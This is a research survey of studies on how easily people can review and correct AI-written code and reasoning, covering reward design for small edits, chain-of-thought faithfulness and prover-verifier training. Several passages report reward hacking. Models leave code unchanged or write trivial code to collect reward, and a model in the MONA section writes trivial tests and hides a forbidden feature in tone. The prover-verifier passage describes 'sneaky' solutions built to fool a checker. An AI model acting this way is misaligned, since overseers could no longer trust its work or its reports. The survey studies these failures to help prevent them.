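In all three benchmarks, an agent makes the later changes, though in practice a person usually does. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects and found that people made most of the later changes to code written by agents. A function of 240 lines may be much harder for a person to follow than for a model, so we can infer little about people from the weak effect of complexity on agents. The benchmarks also measure only part of the work of correction, because the agent is told what to change, which reduces the work of finding the fault (F), and software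 does the final rechecking (R).

Rahman and colleagues studied how long lines of code last before somebody changes them. Lines from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than lines written by people. For Devin, an agent that works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's lines changed sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 did. A line may last because it is good or because people are afraid to change it.

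Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured the effort more directly in *Echoes of AI*. They had 75 people, mostly professional developers, extend a Java web application without AI help. Each built on a feature that an earlier participant had added with or without an AI assistant. The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest. This difference could easily be chance, since the 95 percent interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. The study found no sign that AI assistance makes code harder for others to extend, but it could have missed a moderate effect. The earlier participants wrote their code in late 2024, when most used assistants that complete code or answer questions, and none handed the whole task to an agent.

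In Borg and colleagues' experiment, everyone was new to the code they extended. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied people returning to a program they had built with AI help. Fifty-four computer science students built a small web game. Half had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that only explained syntax and gave short generic examples. Both groups then had 20 minutes to add three features, with only the chatbot to help.

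In tests, the students who had used the agent knew much less about their own code, but they extended it about as well as the others. They had started from more complete programs, which made up for their weaker understanding. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. This suggests that they would have had more trouble without the agent's head start.

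How the students worked with the agent may also matter. Those who accepted its edits file by file scored 78 percent on the questions about their code, while those who let edits through by sending the next prompt scored 62 percent. Each group had only six or seven students, and the first group also tended to know more about programming beforehand. Students better understood code that was shorter and had fewer comments. One said comments had shown where to add the new features, but the program as a whole was much harder to understand without a full review of the code.

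## Training experiments on smaller edits and modular code

A user can ask a model to keep its edits small, but she has to remember to do so, and this works better with some models than others. Developers could instead train a model to make small edits by default. Training requires thousands of scored attempts, so researchers usually score them with software that runs the tests and measures how much of the code changed.

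### Scoring a repair

Zhu and colleagues, whose benchmark measured over-editing in short functions, also trained models to do less of it. They used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 0.1 − excess edit distance, if the repair passes the tests

reward = −0.2, if it fails

Excess edit distance is the amount of change beyond the known smallest fix. Suppose one token in a 100-token function is wrong, and the model makes five attempts to fix it. The last column shows what the reward would be if only edit size counted.

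| Attempt | Tokens changed | Tests | Excess distance | Reward | Reward for size alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small repair | 3 | Pass | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Larger repair | 20 | Pass | 0.19 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Rewritten function | 50 | Pass | 0.49 | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| Wrong repair | 1 | Fail | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| No change | 0 | Fail | −0.01 | −0.20 | 0.01 |

The training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for the same function, here −0.16, and makes attempts that score above it more likely. At first, both the small and the larger repair score above average. Once most attempts are small repairs, the average rises and the larger repair falls below it. If the score depended only on the size of the edit, returning the buggy function unchanged would score best.

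Under this reward, a repair that passes the tests but has an excess distance above 0.3 scores lower than a failed one, as in the third row, even though most users would rather have the working repair.

In one comparison, Zhu and colleagues removed the correctness part of the reward, and the trained model still fixed 77.5 percent of the functions. They attribute this to their data, in which the correct repair is always small. But such data wouldn't stop a model from returning the function unchanged, so failed repairs probably still scored −0.2 in this version, though Zhu and colleagues don't specify this.

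### Bugs of a kind the model had not seen

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 4,141 programs with one to ten planted bugs each. They then tested it on the same types of bug and on 20 new types, such as swapping "min" and "max". They compared reinforcement learning with three other methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce the known smallest fixes.
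- **Fine-tuning on selected attempts** has the model write eight repairs per program and trains it to reproduce the three smallest that pass.
- **Preference training** uses the same eight attempts and trains the model to favour the smallest passing repair over the largest.

The last column gives the score on LiveCodeBench, a test of general coding ability on which the untrained model scored 32.6 percent.

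| Method | Correct: familiar bug types | Correct: new bug types | Excess distance: new bug types | General coding ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on selected attempts | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to undo particular bugs, and it nearly halved the model's general coding score. Its edits on new bug types were tiny on average, but that average makes the result look better than it is because it includes only the repairs that passed. Reinforcement learning was about as accurate as preference training on new bug types, its edits had roughly half the excess, and it was the only method that did not reduce general coding ability. It used sixteen attempts per program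 instead of eight, but a run with eight still gave 76.3 percent correct and an excess of 0.030.

In a second version of the experiment, each program had exactly one bug. The untrained model fixed 74.5 percent of the programs, with an excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, it fixed 75.3 percent, with an excess of 0.024, so training removed nearly three quarters of the over-editing without reducing accuracy.

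Zhu and colleagues also trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged. The largest adapter they tried did about as well as full training on all these measures. They conclude that making small edits is a preference the model can easily acquire, rather than a new skill. A developer could switch the adapter off for tasks that need extensive rewriting.

The models also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, although they had been trained on planted bugs in Python. The 4-billion-parameter model's average edit shrank from 52 tokens to 35, and a 14-billion-parameter version's from 40 to 35. But the smaller model fixed only about 7 percent of these bugs and the larger one about 15 percent, both before and after training. Models this small are much less capable than the coding agents that people use.

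### Training for correctness alone can make edits larger

Unless a bug was planted, the smallest fix is usually unknown. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward that doesn't require knowing it. The model writes 32 faulty versions of each correct program. Software keeps four that differ as much as possible and discards any that still pass the tests. The model then practises repairing the remaining versions.

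A wrong repair scores 0. A correct one scores 1, minus a deduction that depends on how large it is compared with the model's other correct repairs of the same program. In the main Python experiment, the deduction was at most 0.05 and applied only when at least 80 percent of the attempts on a program were correct. Even a large correct repair therefore scores higher than any wrong one. When every attempt is correct, the scores differ only because of the repairs' sizes.

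The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Python and on Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. A repair counts as minimal if it changes no more lines than the reference fix.

| Version of the model | Python: correct | Python: correct and minimal | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Untrained, asked for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
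| Trained for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained for correctness and small edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training for correctness alone produced more correct repairs but far fewer minimal ones. Developers commonly train coding models with rewards for passing tests, so such training may be one cause of over-editing in commercial models. However, the evidence comes from two small models, and with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python, the share of minimal repairs hardly changed while the share of correct ones rose from 54 to 81 percent.

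The Verilog result probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers built the test from the same collection of programs as the training data and again had models plant the bugs. In a tougher test, they trained the model on Python and then had it repair Verilog. The model trained for correctness alone fell from 57 to 49 percent correct, while the one trained with the size deduction stayed about as accurate as before and made more minimal repairs.

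When Ke and colleagues raised the maximum deduction from 0.05 to 0.25, the share of Python repairs that were correct fell from 91.2 to 88.8 percent, and the share that were also minimal fell from 81.6 to 77.9 percent.

### Editing code that another model wrote

People often switch between models, so a model may have to edit code in an unfamiliar style. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) had five models write their own versions of functions from projects written in Rust. Each model then made the same changes, based on real pull requests, to every version. In 14 of 16 pairings, the four models with downloadable weights made smaller edits to their own code than to the other model's code, although only seven of the differences were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such pattern.

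The researchers then trained Olmo3 7B, which had made the largest edits, on 355 tasks with code by another model. They multiplied two scores to get the reward:

reward = similarity × test score

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × size of the model's change / size of the developer's change)

The size of a change is roughly the number of characters changed times the number of lines changed. The test score gives 0.2 for code that compiles, up to 0.4 for still passing the tests that the function passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for passing tests of the new behaviour. An edit that earns the full test score of 1 and is as large as the developer's scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 overall.

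The test score only partly removes the incentive to leave the function unchanged. An unchanged function that still compiles passes all the old tests and none of the new ones, so its test score is 0.6. Its similarity is almost 1, which gives a reward of about 0.6. A correct edit with 50 percent more lines and characters than the developer's gets a reward of only about 0.57. When the model has a low chance of making a change correctly, leaving the function alone can have a higher expected reward. After training, the model returned 20 percent of the functions unchanged.

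Training reduced the size of Olmo3's edits by about half or more, whichever model had written the code. Edit size was measured on a scale where 0 is the smallest edit that any tested model made for a task and 1 is the largest. On code by Qwen3.5, the average fell from 0.54 to 0.20. But on the tasks that Olmo3 solved both before and after training, the average fell only from 0.31 to 0.22, so part of the reduction came from edits that failed or did nothing. The share of edits that passed every test rose by 2 to 8 percentage points on other models' code and fell from 24 to 20 percent on Olmo3's own. A detailed prompt asking for minimal edits did not reliably reduce their size.

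The trained model also often renamed an identifier without updating every place that used it. The user then has a short patch to review but has to find and change the remaining places herself, so the reward has moved the work of carrying the change through (P) from the model to her.

### Learning which parts to copy

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFT* that supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, can also produce smaller edits. They used 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs. The model learns to predict the corrected program token by token, and mistakes count double on tokens it could have copied from the faulty version.

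One test bug was in a loop that should have used "continue" to skip a single option but instead used "break", which ended the loop. The untrained model rewrote the surrounding condition, and its repair failed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model fixed the bug but added an unnecessary check for empty text. With the new method, it only changed "break" to "continue".

The table gives results for three base models on Defects4J, the collection of real Java bugs that Zhu and colleagues also used. Edit size is the average number of characters changed in repairs that passed the tests.

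| Base model | Correct: untrained | Correct: ordinary fine-tuning | Correct: PAFT | Edit size: untrained | Edit size: ordinary fine-tuning | Edit size: PAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.7% | 10.2% | 13.0% | 191 | 102 | 69 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 7.9% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 138 | 110 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8% | 6.1% | 10.1% | 143 | 94 | 81 |

Asking DeepSeek-Coder for a minimal change raised the share of correct repairs to 8.3 percent but left the edits as large as before. Counting copied tokens four times instead of twice made the results worse, with 8.2 percent correct and an average edit of 107 characters, probably because the model learned to copy code at the expense of learning to fix it.

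Ordinary fine-tuning did much less harm here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the training programs contained more varied mistakes than a fixed list of planted bugs. But Yang and colleagues measured only how well the models repaired code, so we don't know whether the models' general coding ability suffered.

Three people also chose between pairs of patches for 50 bugs, with instructions to prefer patches without unnecessary modifications. They mostly chose the patch that changed fewer characters. Their choices show that counting changed characters detects unnecessary changes, but they do not show that smaller patches take less time to review.

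### When the smallest edit is the wrong one

All four training studies use tasks that one function or one file can solve, and most of their bugs have a short known fix. In a larger program, the smallest edit can make later corrections harder. Suppose a sales program contains the exchange rate in forty places, and one says 1.18 instead of 1.08. The smallest repair changes that one number. A programmer who expects the rate to change again might replace all forty with calls to one function, but a reward for small edits would penalise her solution heavily.

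Tests create a similar problem. Coding agents often add useful tests to their patches, and a reward that penalized every added line would discourage this. Zhu and colleagues avoid these problems by limiting their method to local repairs, so it doesn't show how to get a model to write modular code in the first place.

### Prompting for modules

The first attempts relied on prompts and used modules mainly to get a correct program. In *Parsel* (2022), a language model divides a task into short descriptions of functions and writes several versions of each function. Software then tests combinations of these versions until it finds one that works. For three functions with eight versions each, the model writes 24 versions, which can be combined into 512 programs. If each function has its own tests, the software can check the 24 versions separately instead of testing the combinations. *CodeChain*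 (2023) selects useful functions from a model's earlier attempts and asks the model to reuse or adapt them in a revised program.

*Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation* (Kang, Seo and Kim, 2024) found little support for the idea that models write better programs if they learn from modular examples. An earlier study had reported a benefit after GPT-3.5 rewrote the examples in modular form, but the rewriting might have improved them in other ways too. Kang and colleagues therefore had programmers paste the body of each function in the rewritten examples back into the main program, which removed the modules and kept everything else.

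On a set of programming contest problems, modular examples helped some models slightly and hurt others. DeepSeekCoder 33B solved 9.4 percent of the problems with modular examples and 8.8 percent with non-modular ones, while Code Llama 7B solved 2.6 percent with modular examples and 4.4 percent with non-modular ones. A smaller DeepSeekCoder model did worse after fine-tuning on modular programs, solving 6.1 percent of the problems compared with 8.7 percent after fine-tuning on non-modular programs.

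Kang and colleagues tested whether the first program was right, so these results provide little evidence about how easily anyone could change it. Their measure of modularity only compares the number of functions in a program with the number its complexity seems to require. Parnas's two versions of the indexing program could get the same score, even though design changes usually affect fewer modules in one of them.

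Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, did test later changes to code. Their system gives several copies of a model different jobs, such as analysing the requirements, choosing a design, reviewing it, writing the code, and testing and repairing it. They then changed the requirements of each problem, for example by adding a feature or a different input format, and had GPT-4o-mini adapt the program. The table shows results for a set of problems of mixed difficulty. A modification counts as successful if at least one of five attempts passes the tests.

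| How the first program was written | Successful modifications | Lines changed, as a share of the program | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 35.5% | 140% | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with MaintainCoder | 50.5% | 29% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 59.5% | 131% | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with MaintainCoder | 62.5% | 29% | 18.6 |

With MaintainCoder, the share of the program that changed fell by more than three quarters, but the number of changed lines did not fall consistently. Across the three harder sets of problems, that number was slightly higher in five of six comparisons. The share fell mainly because its initial programs were much longer. Wang and colleagues consider the share a better guide to maintenance effort, since good restructuring can add lines. But a reviewer has to read the changed lines, and there were about as many with MaintainCoder as without it.

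The higher success rate is better evidence, but modular design may not be the main reason for it. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate in the table fell only from 50.5 to 49.0 percent without the design review, but fell to 40.0 percent without the step that tests and repairs the first program. Pan and colleagues similarly found that agents had trouble building on their own code mostly when it already contained faults. On one of the other problem sets, though, the design review raised success from 20 to 27 percent.

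### Rewarding code that is easy to change

Training a model to write maintainable code requires a way to score maintainability. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses the rating from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for style problems and likely errors. This rating is quick to compute, but it describes the code in its current state. Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of this kind generally did not explain whether an agent could build on the code later.

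Models can also exploit a quality score. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to make generated code more readable, efficient or secure. When the reward depended on a single automatic measure of quality, some models learned to write trivial code, because a program that does almost nothing has few flaws for a checker to detect. Rewarding small edits without running the tests creates the same problem.

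Kadam also compared 66 techniques with the simple alternative of generating several programs and keeping the one that an automatic checker rates best. With the same number of model calls, only one technique clearly beat this alternative on the technique's own main target, about as many as we would expect by chance. A developer who wants cleaner code should therefore try this selection method before training a model. Kadam found no well-documented study that trained a model with a learned score for maintainability and then measured the result independently.

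A more direct method would have an agent attempt several follow-up changes to each program the model writes, and give the model a higher reward if they succeed. The benchmarks by Patel and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues already use experiments of this kind, but only to evaluate code. Two limited searches of recent preprints found no study that uses the results as a training reward, but they may have missed one.

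Cost is one obstacle. If a model wrote 16 programs for each training task and an agent attempted five changes to each program, a single task would require 80 agent runs. Each change cost 6 to 91 cents in *Fixed or Deleted?*. At those prices, a task would cost 5 to 73 dollars, and training uses thousands of tasks. The reward would also favour code that agents find easy to change, and people may not find the same code easy to change.

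### Plans and people's time

The same approach could work for plans. *Parsel* also generated plans for robots, and they were more accurate than those from an earlier method, but this again relied on prompting. A trainer could take the broken plans from the benchmark for AMBIPOM, the tool that shows plans as graphs, and reward a model for repairing them with few changes. Carrying out each repaired plan would test whether it worked. Training models on plans that people write for each other would be harder, because software can't carry out a plan to reorganise an office, for example, and check the result.

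The training experiments described here used edit size as a reward, rather than measured human effort in making corrections, because software can calculate edit size instantly. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, sixteen attempts at each of the 4,141 training programs would produce about 66,000 repairs, which would take a person 1,100 hours to review at one minute each.

Developers of coding agents already have records of what users do with a model's output. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an account of building rewards for coding agents, says developers still use this feedback largely passively, by extracting it from past sessions for later training. The records could in principle show how long someone worked on a patch before accepting it. But a short time might mean either that the patch was easy to check or that nobody checked it, so a model trained to minimise that time could learn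 to write patches that look fine at a glance. To tell the two apart, researchers could plant known faults in some of the patches and count only the time of reviewers who found and fixed them.

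## Training experiments on reasoning that people can check, and the loss of accuracy

When a programmer corrects a line of code, the computer runs the corrected line, but correcting a line of a model's reasoning can correct the answer only if the answer depends on that line. Researchers have tried to make models write reasoning that their answers depend on, or that people can at least check, and some have measured the resulting loss of accuracy.

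### Planting a mistake in the reasoning

In the usual test, a researcher puts a mistake into one step of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, then lets the model continue and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the researcher changes the exchange rate in the sales plan from 1.08 to 2.08, and the summary still gives German revenue as 10.8 million dollars. That figure can't have come from the stated rate, so correcting a wrong rate in that step would probably have had no effect either.

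Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used this test in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* to compare three ways for a model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In the first, an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons in free prose. In the second, it breaks the question into sub-questions, such as when each band formed, and asks and answers them all in one pass. In the third, it gives each sub-question to a fresh copy of itself that doesn't see the original question, then combines the answers. This third method is factored cognition with models in place of people. The model was an early one, built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

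| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one pass | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answer changes after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts made the final answer depend most on the stated steps, but it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. The model got 79.7 percent right without writing any reasoning, so separate contexts kept only a third of the gain from reasoning. Some of the sub-questions it wrote made no sense without the original question, which probably explains part of the loss. Targeted revision of plans lost accuracy in a similar way when the model had too little context.

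Answering sub-questions in one pass barely reduced accuracy and tripled the share of answers that changed. But this method did worst when the user hinted at a wrong answer. The model's reasoning never mentioned the hint, so a reader looking for the faulty step would not have found the cause of the error.

Even with separate contexts, two thirds of the planted mistakes did not change the answer. Some of them must have been harmless. For example, moving Paramore's founding from 2004 to 2002 doesn't change which band came first, because The Shins formed in 1996.

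### What a changed answer means

How much an answer depends on the reasoning also varies with how hard the question is for the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted mistakes in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on questions it had answered correctly. The mistakes led to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time on grade-school maths, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of mistake differed between these sets, but wrong numbers planted in harder arithmetic led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time. A small model that had learned from a reasoning model followed fewer of the planted mistakes.

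The steps seem to matter most on the questions where the model needs help, which is partly good news for someone who wants to correct its reasoning. It also means that an unnoticed error is most likely to affect the answer on those questions.

If the answer doesn't change after a step is corrupted, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and repaired it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) removed the original question, so that the model had only the corrupted reasoning to go on and couldn't solve the problem again from the start. Models, especially larger ones, could still reach the right answer.

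A changed answer can also mislead. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the test partly measures where the answer appears in the reasoning, because models tend to output an answer already written there rather than the correct result of their own calculation. This supports hiding the old numbers after a correction, as *Deep Interaction* does.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing the text of a reasoning step with changing the model's internal state. They gave Qwen3-4B, another small model, puzzles that required it to look up a chain of invented facts. Editing a stated step produced the answer that the edit implied in 88.2 percent of cases. When they replaced the model's internal activations at that step and left the text unchanged, the matching figure was 76.9 percent. They conclude that text editing overstates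 how much the answer depends on the stated steps. This matters to someone who reads the reasoning to find out what the model is doing, but someone who corrects a step edits the text, so the 88.2 percent figure is closer to what she would experience.

A reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the reasoning produced it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between the faithfulness of reasoning and the correctness of the answer.

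### Whether models use a correction

The manager wants to replace a wrong step with a right one, and planting a mistake does the reverse. A model might reject a wrong step because it detects the error, yet still accept a right one. It might also accept the right step but be unable to continue from it.

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 334 maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 128 times each. The model compared a failed attempt with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step, and wrote a replacement for it. The researchers then had it continue from different points.

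| The model continues from | Successful attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 of 334 |
| The correct steps before the error | 0.07% | 31 of 334 |
| The same steps and the original wrong step | 0.07% | 29 of 334 |
| The same steps and the replacement | 1.56% | 80 of 334 |
| The same steps and a replacement by a larger model | 2.87% | 101 of 334 |

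One corrected step made success about 22 times as likely. Going back to just before the error and trying again did not help, so the gain came from the content of the correction. But more than 98 percent of the corrected attempts still failed, perhaps because problems this hard have further steps the model can't manage. When the model wrote the replacement step without seeing the reference solution, success rose to only 0.17 percent. Whoever writes the correction has to know something the model doesn't, as the manager knew the right exchange rate.

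Models seem to gain less from a long stretch of another model's reasoning. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten models the first 20 to 80 percent of a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems the ten could rarely solve alone. With this help, the best model solved 9.2 percent of the maths problems that were too hard for all ten. Scores on coding problems reached 47.3 percent, but the supplied reasoning for those problems usually contained the answer already.

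On easier problems, models use a correct step they are given, but may check it first. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted a correct step written by another model into a solution. One reasoning model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued. When the inserted step was wrong, the nine models usually recovered, but eight of them produced reasoning that was 9 to 32 percent longer.

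Rewording the reasoning without changing its content did the most consistent harm. The rewording removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style, caught fewer of their own errors, and mostly stopped sooner. Someone who tidies up a model's reasoning while correcting it could make the answer worse.

Telling a model which step is wrong may be enough for it to correct the mistake. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary software checks each equation as a model writes it. If the two sides don't match, the software deletes everything after the faulty line, adds a note saying that the line is wrong, and lets the model continue. The note includes the mismatched numbers but not the correct step. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points for three models, and by 6 to 10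 points among the answers in which the software detected an error. The models wrote only 6 to 7 percent more text. The software can't detect a misread question or a poor strategy, so a person still has to find those faults.

These results suggest correcting reasoning by replacing the first wrong step, removing the results that came from it, and leaving the wording of the earlier steps alone. The beginning is also worth reading most carefully. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a slight error in the first step substantially lowered accuracy, and von Recum and colleagues also found early changes more disruptive than later ones. However, the models given corrections in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may respond better.

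Developers could also train a model so that its answers depend more on its stated steps. *LIFT* (2025) scores each step by how much less likely the original answer becomes when a different statement takes the step's place:

faithfulness of a step = log p(answer with the original step) − log p(answer with the altered step)

The score is 1.1 if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, but only 0.06 if it falls to 0.85. The method then fine-tunes the model to raise this score. *CASE* (2026) aims for a stricter condition, under which the question can influence the answer only through the written reasoning.

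A model that met this condition would respond to every mistake as well as every correction. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran into this problem with GPT-3. Writing out the steps of a nested sum raised its accuracy from 15 to 66 percent on the simplest sums, but a single wrong step often spoiled the answer. The ability to recover from a bad step makes a model more accurate when nobody is checking its work, but it may also make the model less responsive to a checker's corrections.

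### Feedback on each step or on the answer

Process supervision trains a model on people's ratings of each reasoning step, while outcome supervision uses only the final answer. Process supervision should produce reasoning that people can check, because people approved similar steps during training. Researchers had two reasons to expect it to reduce accuracy. It could steer a model away from good methods that the raters didn't recognise, and rating each step is expensive, so the model would have less feedback to learn from.

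In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers alone, using grade-school maths. The two methods produced similar numbers of right answers, and feedback on final answers needed less labelling. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 percent in the best earlier work to 3.4 percent in theirs, but this required either feedback on the steps or a learned reward model that imitated it.

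In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) then found a gain in accuracy on harder problems. They trained one model to score solutions using 800,000 human marks on single steps, and another using only final answers. They then used each model to pick the highest-scoring of many solutions to each problem. The pick was correct for 78.2 percent of problems with the model trained on steps, and 72.4 percent with the other. The experiment tested only the choice between finished solutions, so it didn't show that training a model to write approved steps would make it better at solving problems.

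Training on outcomes has nevertheless become the dominant method, because software can check a final answer with almost no computation. But it treats every step of an attempt alike. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then encourages every step of a right attempt by 0.75 and discourages every step of a wrong one by 0.25. In the sales plan, it would discourage the nine good steps as much as the wrong exchange rate. If all 16 attempts fail, each reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing. In their work on InT, Yang and colleagues found that, at the start of training, more than 80 percent of their olympiad problems had no right attempt.

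They also explain why step-by-step scoring hasn't replaced it. To estimate how good a step is, trainers usually have to run many continuations from it, which takes too much computation when the reasoning is long. Using models that learn to predict these scores can make training unstable. A low score also doesn't indicate what the model should have written instead.

Their alternative is to train on corrections. They fine-tuned the model on its own failed attempts, each cut off at the first error and followed by the replacement step, and then used ordinary outcome-based training. Accuracy on a set of olympiad-level problems rose by nearly 14 percent. So feedback on a single step can still raise accuracy, at least where a reference solution exists. People may not find the model's reasoning easier to check, though, because the training rewards steps that lead to the right answer, whether or not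 a reader can follow them.

### Training against a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) aimed to train models directly for legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for right answers to grade-school maths problems. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

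The training method is a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it tries to write incorrect ones that do.

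The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions what to look out for, so the helpful prover can't rely on superficial tricks. The table shows the reward that worked best, applied to four invented solutions. The verifier's score is relative to the average score for the same problem.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
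| Incorrect but convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that convinces the verifier less than average gets the same penalty as an incorrect one. This may be one reason the method loses accuracy. But training worked less well with a reward that put correctness first.

Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well as they had with its solutions before this training, so the method made the prover more accurate but left its solutions only as legible as they had been at first. The contractors judged whole solutions, so we don't know whether they could have identified the step that needed correcting.

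The model trained to produce reasoning that people can check was much less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60 percent and 80 percent, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

The result also depended on the size of the verifier. One with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. A drawback of the game is that the same model also learns to write subtly wrong solutions when prompted to. Contractors seemed to find these harder to spot with each round, though the researchers warn that this part of the study may have had design flaws.

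Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained the first, the solver, only to get the right answer. The second, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it, and is rewarded only if it keeps the solver's answer. On 1,024 grade-school maths problems, the solver got 57.0 percent right, and 56.9 percent of the translated solutions were right. A model trained with their version of the original game got 22.3 percent right.

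The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, but the comparison may make the new method look better than it is. The model trained with the original game had no chance to reason before writing its solution, and Kim and Lee say that this could be another main cause of its low score. They used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and did not have people judge the solutions. They did notice that the translations became shorter and better structured.

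Another weakness for correction is that a translation must reach the solver's answer, but not necessarily by the solver's reasoning. A clear translation could help the manager find a wrong step and recheck the result. But if she edits that step, the rest stays the same until a model works it out again from her version, and that model may not use her correction.

### Approving one step at a time

Even with feedback on every step, a model can learn a plan that nobody would approve as a whole. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens when a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets a reward for valid tests and another for passing them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests each earn 1 point, but the program then earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so it favours the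 trivial tests by 2 to 1.6.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its own reward. Trivial and non-trivial tests both earn 1 point, so training doesn't favor the trivial ones. To make the model plan ahead, an overseer adds a reward for steps that look useful for later steps. The overseer has to judge this without seeing the outcome.

In the experiment, the model given ordinary training wrote trivial tests, and its programs scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA on the same feedback scored lower on its own tests and higher on the good ones. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, and they penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary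 training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. A reader trying to correct the decision would have found no faulty step to change. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

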